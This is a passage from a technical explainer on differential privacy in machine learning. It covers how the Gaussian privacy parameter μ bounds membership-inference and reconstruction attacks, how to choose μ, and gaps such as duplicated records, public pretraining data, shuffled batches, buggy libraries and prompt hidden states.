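For example, suppose Alice's record contains a random six-digit code, which an attacker has a one in a million chance of guessing. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.75, and adding μ = 1 gives −3.75, so the attacker's chance with the weights is at most Φ(−3.75), or about 9 in 100,000. The weights could make the attacker up to 87 times as likely to guess the code, but the attack would still almost always fail. If a million people each had a random code in the data, an attacker could expect to guess one code without the model and at most about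 87 with it.

| Chance of guessing without the model | Limit at μ = 0.5 | Limit at μ = 1 | Limit at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.009% | 0.29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.33% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 39% | 76% |
| 1 in 2 | 69% | 84% | 98% |

Even at μ = 2, a secret that is hard to guess stays fairly safe, but an attacker who has already narrowed it to ten possibilities can use the weights to guess much more accurately.

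As with membership inference, a single (ε, δ) pair gives a good limit in some cases and a useless one in others. For a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, the pair (4.4, 10⁻⁵) also limits the success rate of an attack on the six-digit code to about 9 in 100,000. For a secret with ten equally likely values, it gives a limit of 99%, while the true limit is 39%.

Kulynych and colleagues found a similar gap for the state-level data in the 2020 US Census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis of that pair, an attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over guessing. An analysis with Rényi divergences lowers that limit to 73 points, and the trade-off function lowers it to 52. A looser analysis also lowers accuracy, since a developer has to add more noise to meet the same target. When Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment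 of film reviews and limited reconstruction attacks to a gain of 15 points, the model reached 52% accuracy with the Rényi analysis and 70% with the trade-off function.

### What the bound assumes

The baseline has to include everything the attacker knows, including all the other training records. If Alice's code also appears in her husband's record, the baseline is 100% and the bound is useless, which is one reason repeated records are a problem.

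The success rate is also an average over the values the secret might take and the noise in training. An attacker who always guesses 123456 succeeds every time against someone with that code. The average can be especially misleading for a rare medical condition. If 1% of patients have it, guessing "healthy" for everyone is right 99% of the time, so a limit on overall accuracy provides almost no guarantee for the patients who have it. For those patients, the developer should use the replace-one value of μ and Bayes' rule. If that value is 1, a positive result from an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can raise the attacker's belief from 1% to 16%, as it can for membership.

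Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could make a release look safe by choosing an unrealistically low baseline. They suggest modelling particular attackers, such as a marketer with no particular target who guesses someone's HIV status from how common HIV is in the population, or a journalist who first looks up the target's age and background. For a public model release, Kulynych and colleagues recommend using the worst case over all baselines. Under GDP, no attack can gain more than 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 over its baseline, which is the same quantity as the membership advantage. At μ = 1, the possible gain is largest at a baseline of 31%, which an attack could raise to 69%.

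The formula is valid under either neighbour relation if μ was calculated for the same relation, even though the add/remove figure overstates how hard it is to tell two versions of a record apart. For example, suppose Alice has a disease with probability 1/2. In a single full-batch step of DP-SGD with σ = 1, her record adds C to one coordinate of the gradient sum if she has the disease and subtracts C if she doesn't. An attacker who subtracts everybody else's contribution and guesses from the sign of the remainder is right with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

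Under add/remove, this step has μ = 1, and the formula with a baseline of 50% gives 84%, which is exactly the attack's success rate. Kulynych and colleagues conjectured that some non-trivial case would meet their bound exactly, and this is one. Under replace-one, the step has μ = 2 and the formula gives 98%, which is valid but loose. Kulynych and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for secrets with only two possible values, which requires the replace-one relation. If the two values are equally likely, this bound is Φ(μ/2), which is again 84%. Using the add/remove μ in the sharper formula would be a mistake, because it would give 69%, which is below the attack's success rate.

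The limit can be lower if the attacker already knows roughly what the record contains. For Gaussian noise added to a result, *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) proves the same kind of bound with Δ/σ in place of μ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Δ is the most the result can change when one candidate record is replaced with a nearby one. If all the candidates are similar, Δ is small, and seeing the output helps the attacker less.

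### Picking a record from a list

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle had earlier found the reconstruction version of this bound for DP-SGD in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023). They estimated it by simulating many random outputs as if the record had not been used, then keeping those that gave the strongest evidence that it had been used, up to a share equal to the baseline. The attacker's chance of success is at most the probability of getting one of those outputs when the record was used.

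They also tested how close a real attack could get. The attacker had a list of ten images, one of which was in the training data, and knew all the other training examples. They also saw the noisy gradient from every step. The attack worked like this:

1. At each step, subtract the clipped gradients of all the known examples, which leaves the unknown image's gradient plus noise.
2. Calculate the clipped gradient that each of the ten candidates would have produced.
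3. Measure how well each candidate's gradient lines up with the remainder, using the inner product, and add up the scores over all steps.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest total.

Hayes and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, fine-tuning only the last layer and using the full dataset at every step. At ε = 1, 10 and 100, the attack succeeded nearly as often as the bound allowed. In the same setting, an older bound based on Rényi divergences did not rule out any success rate at ε = 10 or 100. The gap between the attack and the new bound widened with longer lists and a larger ε.

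The close match applies to an attacker who saw every gradient. In an earlier attack, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) used only the final weights. They trained a second neural network to reconstruct a training image from a model's weights. This worked on models trained without differential privacy, but failed on models trained with any reasonable privacy setting.

Hayes and colleagues then showed that runs with the same (ε, δ) can carry different risks. They trained for 100 steps with various batch sizes, adjusting the noise each time to give ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker again had ten candidates.

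| Share of the data in each batch | Limit on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

Reporting the full trade-off function solves this problem. The limit depends on the curve's height at the attacker's baseline, which is 10% here, but ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ describes the curve at much lower false positive rates. Two curves can match at those low rates and still differ at 10%.

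Reporting only μ doesn't always solve this problem. The run with 99% batches is almost a pure Gaussian mechanism, for which ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 0.92. The formula gives a limit of 36%, very close to the simulated one. The run with 1% batches can't have a μ below 0.92, because a smaller μ would guarantee an ε below 4. Its μ therefore gives a limit of at least 36%, although the true limit is about 20%. This run also has only 100 steps, which puts it outside Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb for when μ describes DP-SGD accurately.

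### Reconstructing a record without a list

An attacker with ten candidates needs to learn very little from the model. Recreating an unknown image means learning thousands of numbers, and the noise affects all of them. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, compared the two tasks. They assumed that the attacker could redesign the model so that its gradient was simply a copy of the training image. After clipping, the whole image has a length of at most C, while every one of its N values gets noise with standard deviation σC. The expected correlation between the image and the attacker's copy is then at most

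1/√(1 + Nσ²).

With one full-batch step, σ = 1 and an image of N = 1,000 values, this limit is 3.2%. An attacker who only had to pick the right image from ten could succeed up to 38.9% of the time using the same output. Averaging over T steps reduces the noise by a factor of √T, and since μ = √T/σ, the limit becomes 1/√(1 + N/μ²). For the same image, the limit reaches 71% when μ is about 32.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, proved a more general limit, which covers every private mechanism and every attack. It uses ρ-zCDP, and μ-GDP implies this with ρ = μ²/2. They show that the output contains at most ρ units of information about the record, counted in natural logarithms. At μ = 1, that is about 0.7 bits on average, compared with the 20 bits in a random six-digit code. If a record consists of d independent,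 normally distributed numbers, their result means that

mean squared error ≥ e^(−μ²/d) × the error from always guessing the average.

With d = 1,000 and μ = 2, the attacker's error is at least 99.6% of the error from guessing the average. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also found an attack on private linear regression that succeeds when ρ is far above d. It needs only the published weights and the other training records. Reconstruction in this setting therefore becomes possible at a ρ of around d, or a μ of about 45 for 1,000 numbers.

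However, d is usually much smaller than the number of pixels in an image, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If the data lie in an s-dimensional space that the attacker knows, the change happens at a ρ of around s. If the attacker has five independent numbers left to find, the lower limit on the error at μ = 2 falls to 45% of the error from guessing.

An attacker can also do harm without getting most of the image right. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the attacker wants the four digits on the licence plate in a photograph of a car. There are 10,000 possibilities, so at μ = 2 the attacker's chance of getting the digits right could rise from 0.01% to 4.3%, even if the rest of the reconstruction is blurred. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) addresses this by letting the developer choose which features of a record to measure the error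 in, such as one region of an image or features related to how people judge similarity. The method guarantees a minimum average error in those features, and on four image datasets this minimum was still above zero for values of ε above 10. For a short secret like a licence plate, the chance of an exact match is a better measure than the average error.

### Choosing μ

Developers have more experience with ε than with μ. Bourne and Allison use a common scale from a 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, on which privacy is strong for ε up to 1, reasonable for ε from 1 to 10 and weak above 10. For a Gaussian mechanism at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 1 corresponds to μ = 0.27 and ε = 10 to μ = 2.

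At μ = 2, an attacker could identify 14% of members while wrongly flagging one in a thousand non-members, and could pick the right record from ten candidates 76% of the time. The guarantee alone makes that hard to justify as reasonable. Bourne and Allison point out that the case for the scale's upper two levels rests on common practice and the poor results of known attacks. Those attacks may improve after the weights are public.

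Kulynych and Honkela derived their rule μ = ε/5 from pure differential privacy, for which people already have guidelines, by comparing an attacker's success under the two definitions in three ways:

- **TPR/FPR at a chosen false positive rate.** For a low false positive rate α, GDP limits this ratio to e^ε when μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε·α) − Φ⁻¹(α).
- **The share of accusations that are correct**, for an attacker who catches a chosen fraction of members.
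- **The value of ε at a chosen δ.**

The table shows which μ matches ε = 1 under each comparison.

| Rate or δ at which the two match | Same TPR/FPR | Same share of correct accusations | Same ε at this δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.40 | 0.35 | |
| 10⁻³ | 0.31 | 0.29 | |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.26 | 0.25 | |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The matching μ falls as the events become rarer, because GDP puts no ceiling on the likelihood ratio and a smaller μ is needed to keep the ratio below e^ε. The rule μ = ε/5 is cautious, since for ε = 1 it gives 0.2, which is below every value in the table. Kulynych and Honkela suggest that μ = ε/3 could be enough if rare events can be ignored. For ε = 1 this gives 0.33, close to the values for rates of about one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

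The cautious rule also has limits. With μ = 0.2, TPR/FPR stays below e at a false positive rate of one in a million but exceeds it at one in ten million, which could matter for a model trained on a very large population. Any arbitrariness in the choice of ε also carries over to the rule. The rule is much stricter than the labels used by Dong and colleagues, who describe μ = 0.5 as "reasonably private". Under the cautious rule, μ = 0.5 corresponds to ε = 2.5.

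A developer can also skip ε and start from the harm to prevent. They choose a baseline and the highest success rate they would accept, and solve the attack formula for μ:

μ = Φ⁻¹(highest acceptable success) − Φ⁻¹(baseline).

The next table gives the largest μ that meets some example requirements, rounded down.

| Requirement | Largest μ |
|---|---|
| A secret guessable 10% of the time stays below 15% | 0.24 |
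| No attack gains more than 10 percentage points over its baseline | 0.25 |
| A positive membership test with 0.1% false positives moves a 50% belief to at most 75% | 0.34 |
| A one-in-a-million secret stays below one in 100,000 | 0.48 |

To meet several requirements at once, a developer needs the smallest of their μ values. If membership is public and the only secrets are long random codes, a μ well above 0.5 may be acceptable. For a model trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, membership alone is sensitive, so the membership requirement has to take priority.

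## What does the guarantee leave uncovered?

Released weights can expose someone even when the developer meets a strict target for μ, because μ limits only what one algorithm reveals about one record in one dataset. A person's private information may be spread over several records or appear in data that the analysis left out. The code may also differ from the algorithm that the developer analysed.

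### What counts as a record

The guarantee covers whatever unit the developer chose. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists the units researchers have used for language models, from single words, sentences and documents to everything one user wrote. Small units are convenient because training programs already cut text into short pieces. But hiding one word or sentence protects little beyond a password or social security number that fits inside it.

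To protect users, the developer has to sample users instead of examples at each training step. They then add up the gradients from all of a sampled user's examples and clip the total to length C, instead of clipping each example's gradient. The resulting μ covers everything the user wrote. But a user with a thousand messages now influences a step no more than one message could before, so the model usually needs data from many users to stay accurate.

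Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues point out in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (2023) that the range of possible records also determines which information counts as public. If every possible record is an address in one city, the guarantee limits what an attacker learns about where in the city someone lives, but the city is public. Allowing any address in the country protects the city as well, but may require more noise.

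### Ten copies of one record

Suppose a record appears k times in the data and an attacker wants to know whether it is there at all. The dataset with all k copies and the dataset with none are k steps apart, and μ-GDP limits each step:

1. Let h(α) = 1 − f(α) be the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of α when the datasets differ in one record. A set of outputs with probability α when there are no copies has probability at most h(α) when there is one.
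2. Adding a second copy raises this to at most h(h(α)), and so on for each further copy.
3. Under μ-GDP, h(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ), so each copy adds another μ inside the outer Φ. After k copies, the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + kμ).

This is the limit for kμ-GDP. Dong and colleagues proved the rule for any k records, identical or not. The table starts from μ = 0.5 for a single record.

| Copies | μ for the group | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives |
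|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 28% | 57% |
| 10 | 5 | 97% | 99.6% |

Dong and colleagues would call a guarantee of μ = 0.5 reasonably private, but ten copies of a record raise μ to 5, which allows almost certain detection. Ten releases at μ = 0.5 raise it only to √10 × 0.5, or 1.58, because each release has fresh noise, which partly averages out. Ten copies all shift the same sum in the same direction, with only one draw of noise added. In a full-batch step with σ = 2, for example, ten identical gradients of length C move the sum by 10C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2C. The shift is five standard deviations, so an attacker can reach the limit for μ = 5 exactly.

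Guerra-Balboa and colleagues treat k as a distance between datasets, which also links the add/remove and replace-one neighbour relations. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, a distance of two under add/remove, so μ-GDP under add/remove implies 2μ-GDP under replace-one. The CIFAR-10 classifier with μ = 1.57 under add/remove is therefore 3.14-GDP under replace-one.

Removing duplicates before training solves the problem for exact copies. If the copies all come from one user, making the user the unit of privacy also works. Otherwise, the developer can divide the target μ by the size of the largest group they want to protect. For example, a μ of 0.5 for groups of ten requires a μ of 0.05 for each record. In full-batch training, that takes ten times as much noise as a μ of 0.5 for each record.

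### Secrets in other people's records

A guarantee that covers everything a user wrote does not cover what others wrote about them. Brown and colleagues give the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie the news in a conversation that doesn't include Alice. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves both of Bob's, and even deleting her whole conversation with Bob leaves his message to Charlie.

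A dataset can contain secrets about people who contributed nothing to it. In the published emails of the energy company Enron, Brown and colleagues found an employee who had sent his wife's social security number to a coworker to arrange insurance. She didn't work at Enron, so a guarantee for each employee's emails would cover her number only as part of her husband's data.

If k users mention the same secret, the group rule gives a limit of kμ, which soon becomes useless as k grows. But revealing a secret can still do harm even when many people already know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything. A language model trained on their emails could have learned the names of suspects or sources from hundreds of users' records. Removing duplicates wouldn't have helped much, because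 the emails referred to the same facts in different words.

Brown and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protects a person only as much as withholding one user's data would. Ideally the unit of protection would be the secret, but the developer would then have to find every passage that reveals it, including indirect ones like Bob's question about custody. Automatic filters can remove card numbers and other secrets with a fixed format, but they miss most secrets in ordinary prose.

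Brown and colleagues propose training language models only on text that people intended for the public. A user could then adapt the model to their own messages, provided nobody else uses the adapted version. Restricting the training data this way would rule out much useful text, and sorting text by its authors' intentions is hard. As they acknowledge, private training on the remaining data is still better than ordinary training. Also, kμ is only an upper limit on the leak.

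### Facts about a population

The noise in a published average, such as the cholesterol level mentioned earlier, hides any one person's value but leaves the average useful. An attacker may still learn something from the average about a person, even someone who took no part.

Suppose a hospital's model shows that 90% of people who take a certain drug have a certain disease, compared with 1% of the general population. Carol takes the drug but has never been to the hospital. Anyone who knows she takes it can now raise their estimate that she has the disease from 1% to 90%. Even a perfect privacy guarantee could not have prevented this, because the hospital never had her data.

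If Alice takes the drug and her record is in the data, the guarantee limits only what her record adds. An attacker could already guess correctly with probability 90% using a model trained without her, so the attack formula in the previous section should start from 90%. At μ = 0.5, her record can raise that probability to at most 96%.

Adding more noise is not a sensible way to prevent such inferences, since the model's usefulness depends on learning patterns like this one. If the pattern could do harm, the developer has to leave the sensitive attribute out of the data, restrict who can use the model or withhold it. There is also no sharp line between a population fact and a secret that a small group shares. At μ = 0.5, the guarantee gives almost no protection to a fact that appears in ten records, whether it is a medical finding or a family secret.

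### Pretraining data

Developers often pretrain a model on public web data without privacy protection, then fine-tune it privately on sensitive data. The published μ covers only the fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) stress in *Position* that the pretraining data gets "absolutely no privacy" and that the finished model can still reproduce it. If the same email is in both datasets, the fine-tuning μ does not limit what the weights reveal about it.

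Public pretraining is appealing because it improves accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues report that a classifier trained privately from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. Another classifier, first pretrained on four billion web images, reached 86.8% at ε = 1, which is about as accurate as the best model trained on ImageNet alone without privacy protection.

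Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such a model private, because data that anyone can download may still be sensitive. People post information for a particular purpose, such as contact details on a research paper, and others post things about them without permission. ImageNet, for example, contains pictures of children and pictures with nudity. Someone who finds their details in the output of a "private" model would learn only that the developer didn't think their data needed protection.

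They also doubt that the accuracy gains carry over to sensitive data. A common test pretrains a model on ImageNet and fine-tunes it privately on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has labels for every CIFAR-10 category, so the model has already learned to recognize them. Medical records have much less in common with web data. On one medical image benchmark, a large model pretrained on web data and given no further training was right 59.6% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

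A developer can close the gap by pretraining on selected sources such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether such data would work as well as a huge web scrape. The developer can instead train privately from the start, which Google has tried with large language models, according to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. At a minimum, the developer should say which data the reported μ applies to.

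### Settings chosen on the private data

Before the final training run, developers usually try several learning rates, batch sizes and clipping limits. If they do this on the private data, their choice of settings depends on that data too, and the μ of the final run doesn't account for it.

If the trial runs used to choose settings have no noise, the whole procedure may have no finite μ. In the worst case, one record changes which of two learning rates is chosen, and an attacker who knows all the other records can tell from the chosen rate whether that record was present. A choice among a few settings carries only a few bits of information, so the real leak may be small, but the published figure is no longer a valid limit on it.

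If the trial runs are private too, their μ values combine under the sum-of-squares rule. Twenty runs at μ = 0.5 have a total μ of √20 × 0.5, or about 2.24. To keep the total at 0.5, each run would need a μ of about 0.11. If the developer compares the models on private validation data, that comparison also needs noise and counts toward the total.

Choosing the settings on similar public data and training on the private data once gives a smaller total μ. Privacy loss accumulates across new versions of a model as it does across trial runs. A company that retrains on the same records every year for five years, with μ = 0.5 each time, has a total μ of 1.12.

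### Prompts

Private training protects the training data, but not the prompts people later give the model, which can also contain secrets. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A company that runs the model may store these to save computation, and anyone who obtains them may be able to work out the prompt.

In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested whether private training stops an attacker from matching hidden states to prompts. Bell fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with DP-SGD on 8,000 passages at ε = 2, 4 and 8. The attacker then tried to match hidden states to 1,500 prompts that had not been in the training data, and found the right prompt every time at all three privacy levels.

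DP-SGD adds noise to gradients during training but not to hidden states afterwards, so someone with the weights can compute the hidden state of any candidate prompt and check whether it matches one they have observed. An attacker may not need a list of candidates. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes an attack on the ordinary GPT-2 Small that recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly.

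Protecting prompts needs a separate method, and adding noise to hidden states hasn't worked well so far. Bell tested 1,536 combinations of Gaussian noise, model and layer. No combination both preserved the model's original top choice for the next word at least half the time and kept the attacker's success rate at or below half.

A simpler solution is to run the model on the user's own device, so that prompts and hidden states never leave it. Releasing the weights makes this possible if the model is small enough. Tramèr and colleagues warned that public pretraining works best for models too large to run on personal devices, and that this pushes users to send their data to a company. They have since noted growing interest in powerful small models.

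### Shuffled batches

The μ for a DP-SGD run is usually calculated as if records entered each batch independently, which is called Poisson sampling. Most training programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size, because drawing random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow and much of the software runs best with batches of a fixed size. Many developers therefore shuffle but report the μ for Poisson sampling. This practice goes back at least to Abadi and colleagues' 2016 paper on private deep learning.

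Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how wrong this can be. They considered one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise multiplier | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

Shuffling can reveal which batch contains the disputed record, because the batches all have the same size. Suppose each batch has 100 records and every record except Alice's adds −1 to its batch's sum. Alice's record adds 1 if it is real and 0 if a blank has replaced it. Before noise, her batch sums to −98 or −99 and every other batch sums to −100, so her batch is identifiable in both cases. With Poisson sampling, other people's records don't indicate which batches contain hers.

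The table compares ε at a very small δ, where ε depends on rare outputs, so it doesn't show that an attack with 1% false positives would improve as much. But the reported guarantee is false. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues confirmed this in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) by attacking models trained with shuffled batches. For an image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, they measured a privacy loss of at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. They found violations mostly with small batches and strong attackers, who could insert their own gradients into training.

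Some programs shuffle even less thoroughly, for example by forming the batches first and then shuffling only their order. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.0 for this shortcut when the claimed ε was 0.1. They found it, or a related shortcut called partial shuffling, in 2.6% of the public code repositories for ordinary training that they examined.

GDP offers a simple way to report a shuffled run correctly. If the batches come in a fixed order, each record takes part once per pass through the data, so E passes satisfy μ-GDP with

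μ = √E/σ.

Shuffling can't make this worse, so the formula is also a valid limit for shuffled batches. In the table's first row, σ = 0.5 gives μ = 2, or an ε of about 11. However, the formula doesn't account for the privacy gained from randomness in the batches. For the CIFAR-10 run, it gives 2.72, the earlier figure for known batches, instead of 1.57.

The other option is to change the sampling. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made Poisson sampling practical for very large datasets by preparing the batches on many machines in parallel. They kept the batch size fixed by padding small batches with zero-weight examples and dropping random examples from the rare batch that was too large. Their privacy analysis corrects for the dropped examples. At the same noise level, their models were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling.

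Random allocation, which puts each record in one randomly chosen batch per pass, is closer to ordinary shuffling. Developers can track its privacy with Rényi divergences, as *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes, or with the numerical accountant mentioned earlier. Its batches vary in size because each record is placed independently. Van Dijk and Ertan show with a counterexample that their analysis doesn't carry over to plain shuffling, so a developer can't report the random allocation figure for a shuffled run. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) found that most practical implementations still shuffle but report Poisson figures.

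### Faults in the code

Even with the right sampling scheme, a small programming error can invalidate the guarantee. μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so if a program assumes half the true sensitivity, it will report a μ of 0.5 when the true value is 1. The model still trains normally, and its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source privacy libraries, including Opacus, SmartNoise SDK and Diffprivlib, and found 13 violations that affected their guarantees. These included sensitivity errors in data preparation and steps that depended on the private data when they shouldn't have. Their test works like this:

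1. Run the program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise.
2. Run it again on a neighbouring dataset, but replace the output of each noisy step with the recorded one.
3. Check that everything computed from those outputs is the same in both runs. Any difference means that private data is leaking around the noise.
4. Compare the inputs to each noisy step. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the program is adding too little noise.

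Because the second run reuses the first run's noise, one pair of runs can expose a fault and show where it is. An attack on the finished model may need thousands of runs and can't identify the faulty step even if it succeeds. The basic test assumes that the noise-adding functions work correctly, so Cebere and colleagues add a statistical test for functions that nobody has checked.

They recommend running these tests automatically whenever the code changes. A test can miss a fault that appears only on datasets it didn't use, so developers should also build their programs from well-checked components. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics track sensitivity automatically, but moving an existing system to them can mean rewriting much of it. A developer can also publish a cryptographic proof that the program followed its description, and the proof doesn't reveal the data. It also doesn't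 show that the description itself satisfies the claimed μ.

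## Is the guarantee stronger when only the final weights are published?

The standard calculation of μ for a training run assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every step, but someone who downloads a released model sees only the final weights. The same μ holds for them, because discarding the earlier weights is post-processing. But it may overstate what they can learn, in which case the developer is adding more noise than the release needs.

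The final weights might reveal less because later steps add more noise. Suppose Alice's record enters only the first batch, and the other records' gradients don't depend on the weights. Her record shifts the sum of gradients by C once, while the noise from T steps has a total standard deviation of √T·σC. For an attacker who sees the first step, μ is 1/σ. For one who sees only the final weights, it is 1/(σ√T), which is a tenth as large after 100 steps.

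If her record enters every batch, hiding the intermediate states does not strengthen the guarantee in this example. Her contributions add up to TC, which gives μ = TC/(√T·σC) = √T/σ, the same as for the whole run. An attacker who saw every step would only add the steps together, and the final weights already contain that sum.

In real training, the gradients depend on the weights, so a small change at one step affects all later steps. The effect may fade or grow, depending on the loss function, which measures the model's error.

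### Losses that pull the weights together

A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. It is strongly convex if it also curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount m. It is M-smooth if its gradient changes between any two settings of the weights by at most M times the distance between them. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, has a strongly convex loss once the developer adds a penalty on large weights.

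On a smooth, strongly convex loss, a gradient step without noise brings any two settings of the weights closer together. With a learning rate η below 2/M, the step multiplies the distance between them by at most

c = max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηM|), which is less than 1.

The effect of Alice's record at an early step therefore shrinks at every later step, while each step adds new noise. Feldman and colleagues called this "privacy amplification by iteration" in 2018 and analysed a single pass through the data. Altschuler and Talwar later proved limits on the Rényi divergence that stop growing however long training lasts, as did Ye and Shokri (2022) in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024) proved such limits directly for trade-off functions in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, so their results give a value of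 μ.

A model with one weight and a quadratic loss shows where their formula comes from. Each full-batch step multiplies the weight by c and adds noise with standard deviation v. Alice's record moves the weight by a further s each time, so a single step has μ₁ = s/v. After t steps:

1. Her contributions have shrunk by different amounts, and their total is s(1 + c + … + c^(t−1)) = s(1 − c^t)/(1 − c).
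2. The noise has shrunk in the same way, and its variance is v²(1 + c² + … + c^(2t−2)) = v²(1 − c^(2t))/(1 − c²).
3. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the noise gives

μ = μ₁ · √[ (1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − c^t)/(1 + c^t) ].

Bok and colleagues proved that no smooth, strongly convex loss with the same c has a weaker guarantee than this. Their theorem covers full-batch training under the replace-one relation. It requires a learning rate below 2/M and a limit on how far one record can move the average gradient at any setting of the weights. When the learning rate is at most 2/(M + m), no smaller μ is valid.

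For example, suppose a single step has μ₁ = 0.1 and c is 0.99.

| Steps | μ if the attacker sees every step | μ if the attacker sees only the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.41 |

After 100 steps, the final weights are hardly safer to publish than the full record, but μ for the final weights then levels off at 1.41. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker with the final weights could detect at most 18% of members, even after 10,000 steps.

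### The shifted interpolation argument

With most losses, the distribution of the final weights has no known formula, so the calculation above can't be used. Let X_k be the weights after step k on one dataset and X′_k the weights after step k on its neighbour. Let φ and φ′ be the two updates without noise, which differ by at most s at any setting of the weights.

The ordinary composition proof works backwards from the last step and adds a cost of μ₁ for each one. It has to continue to the very beginning, because only there are the two runs sure to have the same weights. Bok and colleagues avoid this by constructing a third run, X̃, which starts on one of the real runs and ends on the other:

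1. Pick a step τ and set X̃_τ = X′_τ.
2. At each later step, mix the two updates: X̃_(k+1) = λ_(k+1)·φ(X_k) + (1 − λ_(k+1))·φ′(X̃_k) + Z_(k+1). The noise Z is the same noise that the run X uses.
3. Set λ to 1 at the last step t, so that X̃_t = X_t.
4. Because X and X̃ share their noise, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The distance between them after step k therefore stays below a fixed number z_k.
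5. Compare X̃ with X′. Step k adds a difference of at most a_k = λ_k(c·z_(k−1) + s), which the noise has to hide. The two runs agree at step τ, so the total is μ = √(Σa_k²)/v.

The values of λ control how quickly the third run moves from one real run to the other. Setting every λ to 1 gives ordinary composition. With two steps and c = 0.5, ordinary composition closes a gap of s at each step, for a total of √2·μ₁, or 1.41μ₁. If the first λ is 0.6 instead, the first step closes 0.6s of the gap and leaves 0.4s. The second step halves the remaining gap to 0.2s and adds a new gap of s, leaving 1.2s to close. The total is √(0.6² + 1.2²)·μ₁, or 1.34μ₁, which matches the formula exactly. The reduction is small over two steps but grows with every further step.

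When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, c is 1 and old differences no longer shrink. A linear loss is convex, and the example with Alice's record in every batch showed that its μ grows like √T. Bok and colleagues therefore also require the weights to stay inside a bounded set, which the program ensures by moving them back to the nearest allowed point after each step. Let D be the greatest distance across the set, and let N = D/s be the number of steps one record would need to push the weights across it. After N steps or more, training satisfies μ-GDP with

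μ = μ₁·√(3N + ⌈N⌉),

where ⌈N⌉ is N rounded up. This is about 2μ₁√N, so it improves on composition once training lasts more than about 4N steps.

They also proved limits for random batches and for batches in a fixed order. They tested the fixed-order version on logistic regression with a penalty, using the MNIST digits and δ = 10⁻⁵. After 50 passes through the data, composition gave ε = 30.51, the best earlier Rényi analysis gave 5.82 and the new analysis gave 4.34. The equivalent μ was about 4.7 under composition and about 1 under the new analysis. After 200 passes, composition gave ε = 83.83 and the new analysis gave 7.58. Test accuracy rose from 90.1% after 50 passes to 91.4% after 200. Secret random batches would have lowered the composition figure too, so the advantage over ordinary DP-SGD is smaller than the differences reported here.

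### A loss that stores the whole run

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so a gradient step can push two nearby settings of the weights further apart. The effect of one record may therefore grow during training.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, showed how bad this can get by designing a loss for which the final weights reveal as much as the whole run. The model has a single weight, and the dataset consists of ten billion zeros, with or without one extra record equal to 1. After the first step, the gradients do the following:

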